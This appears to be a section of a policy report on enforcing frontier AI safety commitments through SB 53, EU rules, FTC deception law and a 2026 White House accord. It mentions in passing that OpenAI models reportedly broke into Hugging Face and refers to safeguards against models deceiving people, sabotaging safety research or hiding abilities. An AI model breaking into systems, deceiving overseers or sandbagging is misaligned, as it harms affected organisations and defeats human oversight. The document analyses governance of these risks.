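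For a large company, the maximum fine is far higher in Europe than in California. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $20 billion, following one clause of its framework would delay a release at a cost of $30 million, and outsiders notice nine breaches in ten. If California's Attorney General acted on half of the noticed breaches and won the $1 million maximum for a single violation, the expected fine would be $450,000. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million, so even if the Commission acted on only one noticed breach in ten, the expected fine would be $54 million. These figures are invented and assume the highest possible fines, which regulators seldom impose. The Californian fine alone gives a rich developer little reason to delay a model, though a lawsuit could also hurt the company by exposing internal documents or frightening investors.

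### The first alleged breach of SB 53

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

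The disputed clause concerns safeguards meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity risk, and argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

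Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to decide whether the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards. OpenAI said the model was not, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test. The Midas Project replied that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) gives the accusation some support, since it describes the model as suited to "long-running tasks". But the card adds that users can steer the model while it works, so the model doesn't necessarily do these tasks independently.

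OpenAI's explanation may not be a complete defence. If the company misread its framework in good faith, SB 53's exemption could cover its statements about complying. The law has no similar exemption for failing to comply, although an honest mistake might reduce the penalty. Read literally, the 30-day rule leaves another gap, because a developer could change its framework, release a model under the new terms and publish the change four weeks later.

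The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No court has yet ruled on what OpenAI's framework required. Other events prompted the office's other actions against AI companies. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that Attorney General Rob Bonta was setting up an AI accountability programme while investigating sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot. In August Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says that a subpoena to OpenAI followed on 29 September and that the office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. Bonta told Cheng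 in a September interview, *Rob Bonta* (2026), that the office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Private groups cannot sue under SB 53, but they can sue under other laws. A legal non-profit and a law firm have brought a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under California's law on computer access and fraud.

### When a false safety claim counts as deception

A developer can also get into legal trouble over its safety promises without breaking an AI law, because the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Since 1983, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

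The FTC has long used this power to hold companies to privacy policies they wrote themselves. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 to settle charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. As with Facebook, the first finding of deception often brings only an order, and the large fine comes if the company breaks it.

Some AI safety promises fit the test better than others. If a developer tells customers that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one without outside testing, the claim is false, and a hospital or bank may well have relied on it. A promise to pause at a dangerous threshold fits less well, because few people choose a chatbot for that reason. The company could also argue that it meant the promise at the time. If it publicly withdraws the promise before acting differently, it faces even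 less legal risk, since it is no longer making the claim.

In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry, begun over the summer, into possible consumer-protection violations. The agency had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena shows only that the agency wants evidence, and the inquiry may not lead to a case.

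California went further on 15 November, when Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. He alleged that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims. A judgment could help establish how much evidence a developer needs before telling the public its models are safe.

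### The White House accord of September 2026

The federal government has meanwhile returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". xAI is part of SpaceX, and later statements name SpaceX instead. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign this one.

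*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's four layers. First, each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and any tendency to hack into systems. Second, an internal team will make sure that these controls work and that any problems get fixed. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors will oversee all of this and receive the reports.

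Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes. The accord also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on five. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. They give trackers something to check, though often not much:

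| Deadline | Promise | What a tracker could look for | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | An announcement naming the team and its head | Whether the team is new and has the power to stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, confirmed by the auditor | What the auditor may see, and whether it is independent |
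| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The published document | Whether the timeline is realistic |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, if the company publishes them | Whether staff follow them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors check whether the company is keeping to the accord | A statement that the committee met, with the date | What the committee learned and decided |

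Only the roadmap has to be public, because the companies promised to announce it. On 1 January a tracker could fairly list any company that hasn't announced one as overdue. A company that has named no auditor may still have hired one, so the fair entry would be "not shown" until the company answers a direct question about it. The promise about the board committee is the weakest, because the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says each company "will aim to" hold the meeting by 31 January. A company that tries and fails has arguably kept its word.

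None of the five promises requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. A tracker could therefore show in February that every promise was kept on time without showing whether any model is safe. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, including measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find.

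The accord has some indirect legal force. If a large developer announced an independent audit that never took place, it might violate SB 53, which forbids misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The FTC could also treat the announcement as deception. A company that missed the deadline and said nothing would run much less legal risk, so trackers should ask every signatory the same questions in writing and publish the replies. A company that answered falsely could then face legal consequences, and the public would at least see which companies refused to answer.

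### Does legal force make companies promise less?

A law can provide the enforcer that most AI trackers lack. But the FDA's record on clinical trials shows that the power to fine achieves little if the regulator hardly uses it. California's Attorney General did sue a leading developer in SB 53's first year, but that lawsuit followed break-ins by AI models, so it doesn't show that the office would act on a missing document or a disputed clause.

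Trackers can make such cases easier to bring. Software can check whether a company has put its framework online, published a model's report by the day of deployment, and justified a change within 30 days. The tracker's operator can then send dated copies to the Attorney General. IPE probably helped China's central government in a similar way, by making offenders easier to find. The arrangement would be fragile, though, because a federal law could override SB 53, and Congress has already tried to override state AI laws.

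The same legal force gives companies a reason to put less in their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 requires little, since a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. Vague wording already helped companies avoid criticism, and now it also protects them from fines. After OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, other companies' lawyers may write clauses more clearly, but they could just as well remove them.

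Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it dropped its promise to pause, which was in the voluntary document. Keeping two documents lets a company try out ambitious promises without risking a fine each time it falls short, which may be better than having it promise only what its lawyers can guarantee. But readers could easily assume that both documents are legally binding, so a tracker should record which one each promise comes from. SB 53's ban on false statements can still apply to the voluntary document, because the ban covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

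The timing of Anthropic's change, soon after SB 53 took effect, is weak evidence that the law caused it. Anthropic blamed competition and the slow progress of governments, and those pressures would have existed without SB 53. A better test would count the specific, checkable promises in each developer's framework before and after the law, and compare the change at developers the law covers with the change at those it does not. Few developers of similar models are exempt, so even this comparison would be rough.

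The laws also limit how far a company can weaken its commitments. A large developer in California cannot withdraw its framework and must publicly justify every material change, which gives change monitors a document to examine and critics a reason to object. Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the European code have even less freedom. They cannot leave cyberattacks out of the framework they give the AI Office, whereas Anthropic was able to remove cyber operations from the risks in its voluntary policy.

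Laws are most likely to help get frameworks and system cards published, because a company cannot change a legal deadline. SB 53 does not require any developer to promise a pause, so developers may respond to it by making fewer such promises. Any that remain in the frameworks the law requires should be harder to break quietly.
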